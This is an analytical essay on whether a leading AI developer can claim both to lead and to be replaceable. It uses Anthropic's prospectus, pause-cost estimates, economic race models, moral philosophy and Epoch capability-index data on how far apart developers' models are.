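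In the September draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were unclear, but also said it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Both may be true. The reward presumably goes to products customers can buy, so it gives a company little reason to hold a product back.

Anthropic has nevertheless held back on its own at least once. It disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). This may be the partial training pause it had already announced.

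After a close reading of the S-1, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did, which is also its public position. He thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. His reading fits Anthropic's behaviour in September, when it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said in its launch announcement that the call applied to models that can fully automate AI research, not to current ones.

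Shareholders would find it hard to stop Anthropic from slowing down. The company is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The co-founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the founders. Anthropic would therefore be less convincing than most companies if it said its investors would never let it stop. But customers could still leave, and lenders would still expect payment, whatever the founders decided.

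### If a rival automates research first

According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI systems build their own successors. He reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic already relies on its models for much of its research, "including our safety research", according to a prospectus passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

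This warning is hard to reconcile with the one about narrowing differences. Rivals can erode the advantage from an ordinary model within months, but the advantage from automated research might grow, because each model would help build a better one. A company that believed this would think it far worse to stop just before research was automated than to stop now, since it might never catch up again.

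The warning makes sense only if a rival could also automate research, so it supports the claim that someone else would build the technology if Anthropic didn't. It doesn't show when that would happen, because it gives no estimate of how far behind the rival is.

The plan also makes it harder for Anthropic to be careful. The company admitted that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News. David Hsu of the Wharton School told the broadcaster that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

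### The price of a six-month pause

Yeni Şafak, citing the prospectus, reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, but didn't name the quarter. This is consistent with the September draft, in which Anthropic wrote that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would have no models left in the age group that brought in most of that quarter's revenue.

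The 80% figure measures how quickly customers move to new Claude models when they can. It does not mean Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue without new releases, since many customers would probably keep using the newest model available, at least until a rival offered something clearly better.

A rough calculation starts from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and assumes that, without the pause, quarterly revenue would have kept growing by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third. In the harshest case, customers abandon each model on the day it turns six months old, so the share of revenue that Anthropic loses rises steadily from zero to 80% over the pause and averages 40%.

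| What happens during the six months | Revenue | Shortfall against continued growth |
|---|---|---|
| New models keep coming and growth continues | $50 billion | None |
| Growth stops but nobody leaves | $34 billion | $16 billion |
| Customers abandon each model at six months | $20 billion | $30 billion |

The middle row may still be too pessimistic, because existing customers could find more uses for the models they already have. The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic about the six months themselves, but it shows how bad the position could be afterwards, with Anthropic earning only a fifth of what it earned before the pause.

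Anthropic could survive even the harshest case for a while. It would take in about $14 billion less than at its third-quarter rate, but it had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). It could not easily withstand a lasting loss of customers. It lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It has also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, and needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup it (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026).

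The calculation applies to a halt in releases. A company that stopped training could keep selling its finished models, so its revenue might hold up for months while its research stalled. A company that withheld finished models would lose sales immediately but could still use them for research. Withholding releases can therefore cost a company more at first than stopping training, even though it does less to slow the frontier.

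### What other filings add

Few of Anthropic's competitors have filed anything comparable. OpenAI has no prospectus to examine and plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, Yeni Şafak reported. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. Wang and Soni found that risks took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus, compared with roughly 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's lawyers may simply have been more thorough. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so readers can't tell from its page count how it rates xAI's position.

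Google and Meta, both long-standing public companies, earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic told investors that it earns "substantially all of our revenue" from AI, so Google could absorb the lost sales from a pause more easily than Anthropic. If Google also insisted that it couldn't stop alone, investors could reasonably ask for an explanation other than running out of money.

### Whether the two audiences hear different things

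In the passages that journalists and thezvi have quoted, Anthropic told investors that its models could lose their edge, that less constrained competitors could gain on it and that it might lose the race to automate research. This is close to what it tells the public. It did not tell investors in these passages that nobody could match it for years. That would be a damaging contradiction if a company also told the public that rivals would build the same thing almost as soon.

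Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* noted that Anthropic presents the share offering itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. An investor who accepts this has to believe that Anthropic's presence changes how AI turns out, which it can't do if Anthropic is replaceable in every respect. Anthropic can avoid this problem by claiming only that its replacement would be less careful.

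Even a sharper difference between the two messages might have an innocent explanation, because keeping customers and leading in research depend on different things. A customer can leave Anthropic if a rival's existing model is good enough for the job, but for the frontier to advance without Anthropic, a rival has to build something that nobody has built yet. A developer could lose half its customers in a month and still be well ahead in research. Its customers could also stay out of habit long after rivals had matched its research.

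The evidence on whether customers would replace Anthropic is mixed. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, Yeni Şafak reported, so customers evidently thought some tasks were worth paying more for.

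Existing customers have also been spending far more. The Indian Express calculated from the prospectus that a group that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending roughly $900 by September, even after counting those who cut back or left. Anthropic said people who use Claude on their own "seed adoption" at work, which can spread to a whole organisation. An organisation that has built its routines around Claude may be slow to switch. But this growth happened while Anthropic was releasing new models, so it is weak evidence of how long customers would wait for the next one.

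If Anthropic paused, customers who left would take their spending to competitors and so help to fund its replacement. That is the main way these figures bear on how soon a rival would make the next advance, though none of them can show the timing.

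## When the two claims can both be true

How soon a rival would make the next advance depends first on how far behind it is. Suppose that developers A and B improve their models at the same speed and that A leads by *L* months. A pauses for *P* months and then carries on as before, while B never slows down. A will reach every new level *P* months later than it would have done. B will reach it *L* months after A's original date, as it always would have. Whichever arrives first sets the frontier, so the frontier is late by the smaller of the two numbers:

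*counterfactual delay = min(P, L)*

Suppose developer A leads developer B by three months. If A pauses for two months, the frontier is delayed by two months and A still leads by one. If A pauses for six months, the frontier is delayed by only three, because B catches up after three months, and A resumes three months behind. The delay would also be three months if A left the field permanently.

So the first *L* months of a pause delay the frontier month for month, and A loses only its margin. After that, A loses its place and the frontier is delayed no further. Anthropic said in June that a lone pause would change the front-runner and little else. That can be true only of a pause longer than the lead, because a shorter one would slow the frontier and leave the front-runner where it was. Even with a longer pause, "little else" is true of timing only if the lead is short, because the frontier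 is still delayed by the length of the lead.

In this model, a developer can say both that it leads and that its stopping would barely affect timing if its lead is a couple of weeks, but not if its lead is nine months, however determined its rivals are.

Suppose there is a third developer, C, and that A leads B by one month and C by nine. If only A stops, progress at the frontier is delayed by one month. If only B stops, there is no delay. If both stop, the delay is nine months. A and B could each truthfully say that stopping alone would hardly matter, but that isn't an argument against an agreement to stop together.

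### When the rival's speed changes

Some of B's speed may come from A, through the spillover described earlier. If B moves at a fraction *f* of its former speed once A has stopped, it takes *L/f* to catch up instead of *L*. If A's lead is three months, B needs four months at three-quarters speed and six months at half speed.

B would also stay slow after catching up, so the delay would keep growing. At three-quarters speed, B takes four months to reach the level where A stopped and another sixteen to make what would have been a year's progress for A. The frontier is then eight months late, even though A's lead was only three months. Even a developer with no lead can matter. If its exit slowed an equally advanced rival by a tenth, each year's progress would take more than thirteen months. A developer with a short lead is therefore replaceable only if its rivals can keep up their pace without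 it.

Arbel and Tokson give reason to doubt that the two claims are always compatible. They argue that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They note that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. A follower that depends on copying may look only a few months behind and still struggle to go further alone, so its measured distance from the leader would understate the delay caused by losing that leader. But developers copy from several sources. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques after DeepSeek released R1. If one developer left, the others could still learn from each other, which would keep *f* closer to 1. Nobody can observe *f* directly while the leader is still working.

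Reallocation has the opposite effect. If A's former chips, staff and customers multiply B's speed by *g*, the catch-up time becomes *L/(f × g)*. Suppose A has a three-month lead, and B loses a quarter of its speed without A's spillover (*f* = 0.75) but then gains a fifth from A's resources (*g* = 1.2). B catches up in about 3.3 months. If the gain outweighed the loss, B would eventually pass the point A would have reached had it continued. With a net gain of 10%, that would happen 30 months after A stopped.

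In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its speed. On that assumption, a rival that doubled its compute would go about 41% faster. To prevent delay entirely, B must cover both A's lead and A's next step in the time A would have taken for the step alone. If A is a year ahead and six months from its next advance, B must go three times as fast as before, which takes nine times the compute. If A is only one month ahead and still six months from its next advance, B needs to go only 17% faster.

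### Making up time after a pause

A lab that pauses training can keep buying chips, so it will have more of them when it resumes. Gan calculates the effect for a single lab during the period between AI fully automating software engineering and AI outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his calculation, the lab's compute doubles every six months whether or not it pauses.

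Suppose this lab does no capability research for the first 12 months, then goes back to spending half its compute on it. By then it has four times as much compute as when it stopped, so it moves faster than it would have and finishes only 5.2 months late. Alternatively, it can follow its old schedule exactly one year late. That now takes only an eighth of its compute, and the rest is free for safety research or customers.

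The simple formula therefore overstates the delay to distant levels if the paused lab keeps buying chips. It is still correct for the next level, which arrives 12 months late. Gan treats the lead as a limit on delay at every level, because a rival could overtake at any of them. A lab that finishes 5.2 months late has still used up a 12-month lead at an earlier level.

The model leaves out the rival, so it can't show whether a lab that had lost first place would regain it. If the rival bought chips at the same rate, the paused lab would have no special advantage on its return. To regain first place, it would need more compute than the rival or better ways of using it. The figures are a scenario built on other people's judgments, and Gan does not present them as estimates of any real lab.

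### When discovery is partly luck

So far, a trailing lab has added nothing to the frontier until the leader stops. Economists who study patent races often assume instead that nobody knows who will make a discovery or when. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm makes an upfront investment that gives it a constant rate of success, and a larger investment gives a higher rate. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. The average wait for that first success is one divided by the sum of the firms' rates.

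Suppose the leading lab has a monthly success rate of 1/6 and two rivals have rates of 1/12 each. The total is 1/3, so the first success comes after three months on average. Without the leader, the total is 1/6 and the average wait is six months, three months longer. The leader is the lab with the best chance of success each month, but neither rival is behind in the ordinary sense, because in this model a lab that has searched for a year is no closer to success than one that began yesterday.

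That three-month average combines two outcomes. The leader has half the total rate, so half the time a rival succeeds first and the leader's exit changes nothing. The other half of the time, the rivals need six more months on average. An executive who said "someone else would have got there before us" would have an even chance of being right about any one discovery, but would be wrong to conclude that the company made no difference on average.

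Even a lab with no advantage over the others speeds up discovery. If three labs each have a rate of 1/9 per month, the expected wait is three months, and it rises to four and a half if one of them leaves. In the first model, one of three evenly matched labs could leave without causing any delay. When luck matters, delays also add up over successive discoveries. If the frontier needs four discoveries in a row and every lab learns of each one immediately, the original three labs take a year on average, while the two smaller ones on their own would take two.

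These numbers apply only if the rivals' effort stays the same, and models differ on whether it would rise or fall. Loury found that each firm invests less when it faces more competitors, so the remaining labs would invest more after the leader left, although not enough to cancel the delay. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reformulates Loury's model so that firms pay running costs until one of them succeeds. Each firm then invests more when it has more rivals, so the remaining labs would invest less after the leader left. The expected delay in the example would be two months if the two rivals raised their rates from 1/12 to 1/10, and four and a half months if their rates fell to 1/15.

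AI development has both kinds of cost. Anthropic's existing commitments to pay for future computing resemble Loury's upfront investment, because a lab can't easily back out of them. Salaries and electricity are closer to running costs. A rival locked into large contracts would probably continue at much the same pace, at least until it had to sign new ones.

Loury's assumption that the firms' chances of success are independent is harder to defend for AI. If all the labs are testing the same idea and it works, they may succeed within weeks of one another, and losing one lab would hardly matter. The patent-race model probably suits the search for a new method better than the work of scaling up an existing model, where the schedule depends more on money and chips. A developer whose advantage is finding new methods should be slower to call itself replaceable, even when its measured lead is short.

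### When rivals respond to a stop

The replaceability claim usually assumes that rivals would carry on if the developer stopped. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that people can race without good reason. She compares AI developers to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. If building AI first is dangerous for the builder too, rivals may be easier to persuade to stop than their present behaviour suggests.

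*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar idea with two firms. Each improves its technology at the same speed until it stops permanently. The more advanced of the two technologies creates a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While that risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival does too. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei expressed roughly this preference at Davos in January 2026, when both favoured a pause if everyone joined.

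If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past a certain level, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will notice and want to stop too. If they notice each other's decisions slowly enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to follow. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. So a prediction that rivals will carry on can be correct partly because everyone believes it, and a developer that repeats it in public may make it a little more accurate.

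This result holds only if firms agree about the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would carry on, as in the low-risk case. A real stop would also be harder to verify than in the model, which assumes perfect observation. Outsiders can detect large amounts of computing, as Gan notes, but they find it harder to tell safety research from capability research.

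*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effect of one lab stopping alone in a race among three. Each lab starts with half its compute in capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35% of compute, and the probability falls to 57%. If a rule held all three labs to the same low level, it would fall to 6%. One lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. This result is consistent with Anthropic's claim that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, but not with a claim that it accomplishes nothing.

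But most of the improvement comes from Gan's assumption that each lab contributes a third of the total danger. Removing one lab therefore removes almost a third of it. By his formula, the probability would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't slow down. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that only the most advanced technology matters, whoever owns it. In their model, if one of two equally advanced firms stops and the other continues, the danger does not change. A developer could defend a strong replaceability claim by arguing that Fudenberg and Koh are right about this and that its rivals would not respond.

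Rivals also might not slow down. Gan finds that when one lab cuts back slightly, the others slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with what they would earn anyway, and speed up if it is small. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two cases. The slowdown from 50% to 35% occurs only because the first lab cuts back so drastically, and that figure, like his others, comes from an illustrative scenario.

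### Which pairs hold

The table applies these results to six pairs of claims. "Holds" means that the two claims can both be true under ordinary assumptions, not that they are true of any actual company.

| Claim to lead | Claim to be replaceable | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our model ranks first | Someone else would build this eventually | Holds | One able and willing rival |
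| We lead by a few weeks | The date would hardly change | Depends on a hidden premise | Rivals can keep their pace without us, and luck matters little |
| We lead by a year | The date would hardly change | Fails | A rival would have to multiply its speed |
| We lead in carefulness | Rivals would build it as soon, but less safely | Holds | Evidence about the rivals' safeguards |
| Others follow our example | Others would ignore our pause | Depends on a hidden premise | Rivals copy cheap measures but not expensive ones |
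| It matters greatly that we lead | Our restraint changes nothing | Fails as stated | See below |

A leading developer would most naturally defend the second pair, but a short lead is not enough to support it. The developer also has to believe that its rivals would do as well without its papers, products and demonstrations that something works, and that the next advance depends mostly on effort and equipment. Both beliefs are reasonable in some cases, but neither follows from close scores at the top of a leaderboard.

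Both claims in the fifth pair may well be true too, since a safety policy burdens a rival much less than a pause does. The developer still needs to say which measures count as minor, because a three-week pause might be less of a burden than a safeguard that slows every product for years.

The last pair of claims needs the most care because both appeal to people who want safer AI. Whether both can be true depends on why leading is supposed to matter.

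One common answer is that a lead gives a developer time to be careful. In Gan's single-lab scenario, a lab that spends a 12-month lead on safety research before resuming development cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Those figures rest on guesses about how productive safety research is, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The extra time is useful only if the developer slows down to use it. If the leader's restraint changed nothing, that time would be useless.

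The developer might answer that it is saving its lead for a more dangerous moment. This is coherent, and Gan's model gives it some support. If safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, and half of what a lab learns early goes out of date by the end, the best time to start the 12-month pause is about nine months in. But waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 27%, from 30% with an immediate pause. Under the model's ordinary assumptions, pausing immediately is best. In any case, a developer saving its lead believes that restraint will change something later, and it ought to say what would persuade it that the time had come.

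The developer might also say that it doesn't know how long its lead is. Suppose it thinks a lead of one month and a lead of five months are equally likely. A two-month pause would then delay the frontier by a month and a half on average, and the developer would have an even chance of losing first place. A one-month pause would delay the frontier by a month in either case, and at worst the developer would end up level with its rival. Uncertainty is a good reason to prefer a short pause to a long one, but it does not reduce the expected delay to zero.

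A second answer is that leading matters because the runner-up is less careful. If so, restraint does make a difference, and the developer's real position is that a long pause would make things worse. This applies only to a pause longer than the developer's lead. A developer three months ahead could stop for two months and still be ahead of its less careful rival.

If the value of leading comes from influence, a developer may not need to be first. One that fell from three months ahead to three months behind would still employ leading researchers, and governments would presumably still talk to it. It would have given up some influence in return for the delay.

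The two claims can both be true if the first is about the company's profits and the second is about the public. Leading may matter greatly to the company because whoever arrives first wins most of the customers, while restraint would change nothing for the public because an equally careful rival would arrive a week later. This requires a market that rewards small leads heavily. In Gan's racing model, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all are level. By the same formula, a three-month lead gives only about 39%. A developer that defends the two claims this way can't also present its lead as a public benefit.

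### Whether replaceability excuses taking part

Even if a developer is replaceable, that might be a poor excuse for doing the work. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who badly needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the results matter, George should apparently accept. Williams objected that this answer ignores George's integrity, because it gives no special weight to the fact that George himself would be doing the work.

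The argument that a careful company should build dangerous AI before a careless one does sounds much like the case for George's taking the job. But Williams describes only one job, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it. An AI company that stays at the frontier doesn't stop its rivals from building their own systems, and in Loury's model its presence makes the first success come sooner. The company may still do some good by taking customers and researchers from less careful rivals, or by showing them safer methods. But it has to produce evidence of that, whereas Williams could stipulate what George's replacement would do.

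Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village, each eating one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a person can be responsible for a share of a harm even when that share is too small for anyone to perceive.

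Developers A and B, with C nine months behind, differ slightly from the bandits because each does the whole of something that the other would do almost as soon, rather than a small part of it. But their excuses fail in a similar way. When each cites the other as a reason to continue, together they give up a nine-month delay that neither could bring about alone. If that delay would be worth having, being replaceable gives A a reason to approach B about stopping together, but does not show that A may carry on without asking.

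## How large the leads are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best public record of how far apart AI developers are. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Since early 2024, the leading developer has usually been one to four months ahead of the next on this index. A handful of other companies are about four to six months behind the frontier.

### How the index combines benchmarks

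A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, which Epoch scores from 0 to 100%. It can separate models only for a while, because weak models score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%. Epoch gets round this by fitting one statistical model to all the results together. It gives each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

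*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 150 and 152 should score 50% and 60%, while models at 165 and 167 should score about 95% and 97%. The gap in capability is the same in both pairs, but a few faulty questions could hide it in the second pair, where scores are close to 100%.

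Epoch infers how difficult each test is from the results of models that took overlapping sets of tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model two points ahead can handle tasks about a third longer.

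### Who has held first place

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4, at just over three months.

This overstates how often the lead passed between companies. In the table of scores and release dates that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes, and first place moved to another company in only nine. OpenAI led from April to November 2025 with four models in succession, and again from December 2025 to June 2026. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, it led about 80% of the time. Anthropic led for about four months in total and Google for less than six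 weeks.

A developer's lead can last longer than its model's time in first place. GPT-5.4 Pro was first for seven weeks before OpenAI released something better, but no other company reached its score for more than three months. The median lead for the 16 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro was three months, calculated from Epoch's table. The shortest was 16 days, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, and the longest was seven months, for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4, which came before these models, led for eleven and a half months.

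The seven-month figure depends on a very small difference in scores. xAI released Grok 4 less than three months after o3 came out, and it scored 146.9 to o3's 147.1. That gap is far too small for the index to measure reliably. If Grok 4 counts as having caught up, o3's lead falls from seven months to under three.

### From points to months

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index and Anthropic's newest model scored 165. Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024. At those rates, OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic equals about 1.6 to 1.7 months of progress on this measure.

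Before April 2024 the frontier gained only about eight points a year, so the same two-point gap would have been a longer lead, of about three months. The conversion from points to months also uses an average rate, but progress comes in jumps. GPT-5 Pro improved on GPT-5 by 0.3 points after two months, while GPT-5.5 Pro improved on GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.2 points after seven weeks.

A two-point gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which took first place in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress. The uncertainty about the gap between two models is probably smaller, because their scores are based on many of the same tests and an odd result on one test may affect both.

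The measured gap between two models can change when the index is revised, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together and new results can change an old model's score. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks would feed into the index. GPT-5.5 Pro led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 points in an earlier edition of the data, published with Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, and by 7.1 points in the September edition. At 14 points a year, the lead grew from just over two months to about six.

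More recent figures show that the leader is still changing. Globaia, a dashboard built on Epoch's data, puts the frontier at 174 and lists 12 changes of leader between labs, compared with nine in Epoch's table up to June. But it gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's September table, so the dashboard's 174 may not be directly comparable with Astra's 167.

The top models were nearly tied in November on the other widely used scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra days after Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable 5.2 stayed ahead only at its maximum setting, where it works longest on each question and costs the most. One setting lower, the top models all scored 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head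 Gets Dumb*.

Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November, but that ranking did not show how long its lead was, because the lead disappeared when users chose a slightly cheaper setting.

### The companies behind the first two

If the top two developers stop together, the delay depends on the companies behind them. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic scored 162.5 on Epoch's index and OpenAI scored 161.7. The next six developers were within about two points of one another.

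The table gives two estimates of how far behind each model was. The first is the time from when the frontier first reached the model's score to the model's release. The second converts the gap between the model's score and Claude Fable 5's into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best released model | Score | Months behind, by date | Months behind, by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
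| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

On these figures, if the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both stopped in August, the frontier would have been delayed by four or five months, provided the others kept their pace. That is longer than the delay if only one of them had stopped. If a third company had also stopped, it would have added very little, because several others were almost level with it. A much longer delay would have required an agreement among most of the companies in the table.

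The order of the companies depends partly on the index. On Epoch's index, xAI's Grok 4.6 was 4.9 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of about four months. On the Artificial Analysis index, both scored 61 in September, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). xAI therefore looks much readier to replace OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index than on Epoch's.

Epoch estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. It also put the average gap at eight points, or six to seven months of progress at the usual rate. The two averages may differ because the first measures how long an open model takes to match a closed one, while the second includes the months between open releases, when the gap widens. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger still, since some evidence suggests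 that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

In August, Google's best released model was about five months behind and belonged to Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. By November, Google had Gemini 4 Carbon, which was at or near the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Google was presumably already well advanced with that model in August, when outsiders could see only the Flash models, so a forecast based on released models would have badly underestimated how soon Google could replace a leader.

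### Leads that releases hide

Every developer has models that outsiders can't test. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 3.6 points, or about three months, ahead of Anthropic's best released model, Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's researchers were already using the unreleased Mythos, and OpenAI had unreleased models too, so the two companies may have been level, or either may have been ahead.

The same problem continued after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains, Anthropic did not release the related Mythos 5 publicly, so nobody could evaluate it independently. Fable 5 was hard to score because its safety system blocked some requests or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it. A tester who counts blocked requests as failures measures what customers can get from the model,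 and may underestimate what Anthropic could do with it internally.

Developers also choose when to release a model, so a company can shorten or lengthen its apparent lead by several months without changing the speed of its research. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its 16 days in first place just before that release. If the model OpenAI described in December was as good as the one it released, Google was never really ahead. The two versions may have differed, so OpenAI could have reached the released model's level sometime between the two dates.

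A developer can be tied overall and still have a large lead in one domain. Epoch calculates separate scores for mathematics, software and cyber, and gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 whose mathematics results are typical of a model at 160. That five-point gap equals more than four months of general progress, although mathematics may advance at a different speed. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reported that it passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. If those claims are right, a halt at OpenAI would delay legal or scientific uses by longer than its general score suggests.

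OpenAI selected these comparisons itself, and some are not like for like. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point advantage over Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK noted that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. Benchmarks can also fail to measure what makes a model useful. thezvi found that most people disliked Astra despite its high scores, because it was bad at working out what they wanted.

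Because of spillover, all these figures may understate the delay if a leader left. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each passed the best model of the day more than once, which they could hardly have done by copying alone. None of the other five companies in the table had held first place on Epoch's index by August, which may be because they depend more on the leaders or because they had fewer chips. The estimate for one leader stopping is therefore probably more reliable than the estimate of four or five months for two stopping.

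### What a leader could do with its lead

Based on the public record, a developer in first place can usually claim only a short lead, which in late 2026 would be weeks or perhaps two months. To claim a longer lead, it needs evidence about its own unreleased models and those of its rivals, and it can supply only the evidence about its own.

A short lead fits Amodei's January prediction that rivals would be "nearly as fast". The 16 leads since early 2024 give a rough idea of how long a leader could pause without losing the lead. If each leader had stopped on the day it released its model, a one-month pause would have outlasted the lead in two cases, a two-month pause in six, and a six-month pause in 15. The leads are not independent, since OpenAI often set a second record before anyone had matched its first. These counts also leave out whatever the leader had built but not released, which might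 have kept it in front for longer.

A leader doesn't know how long its lead will last. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, a lead worth about three weeks. No other company matched it until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, nearly three months later. Anthropic could have worked out the three-week figure in June, but how long it actually stayed ahead depended on models that OpenAI had not yet released.

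## How compute and talent affect the delay

Reallocation shortens the delay only if the leader's chips and researchers actually end up with its rivals.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and more powerful chips count as several H100s.

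| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
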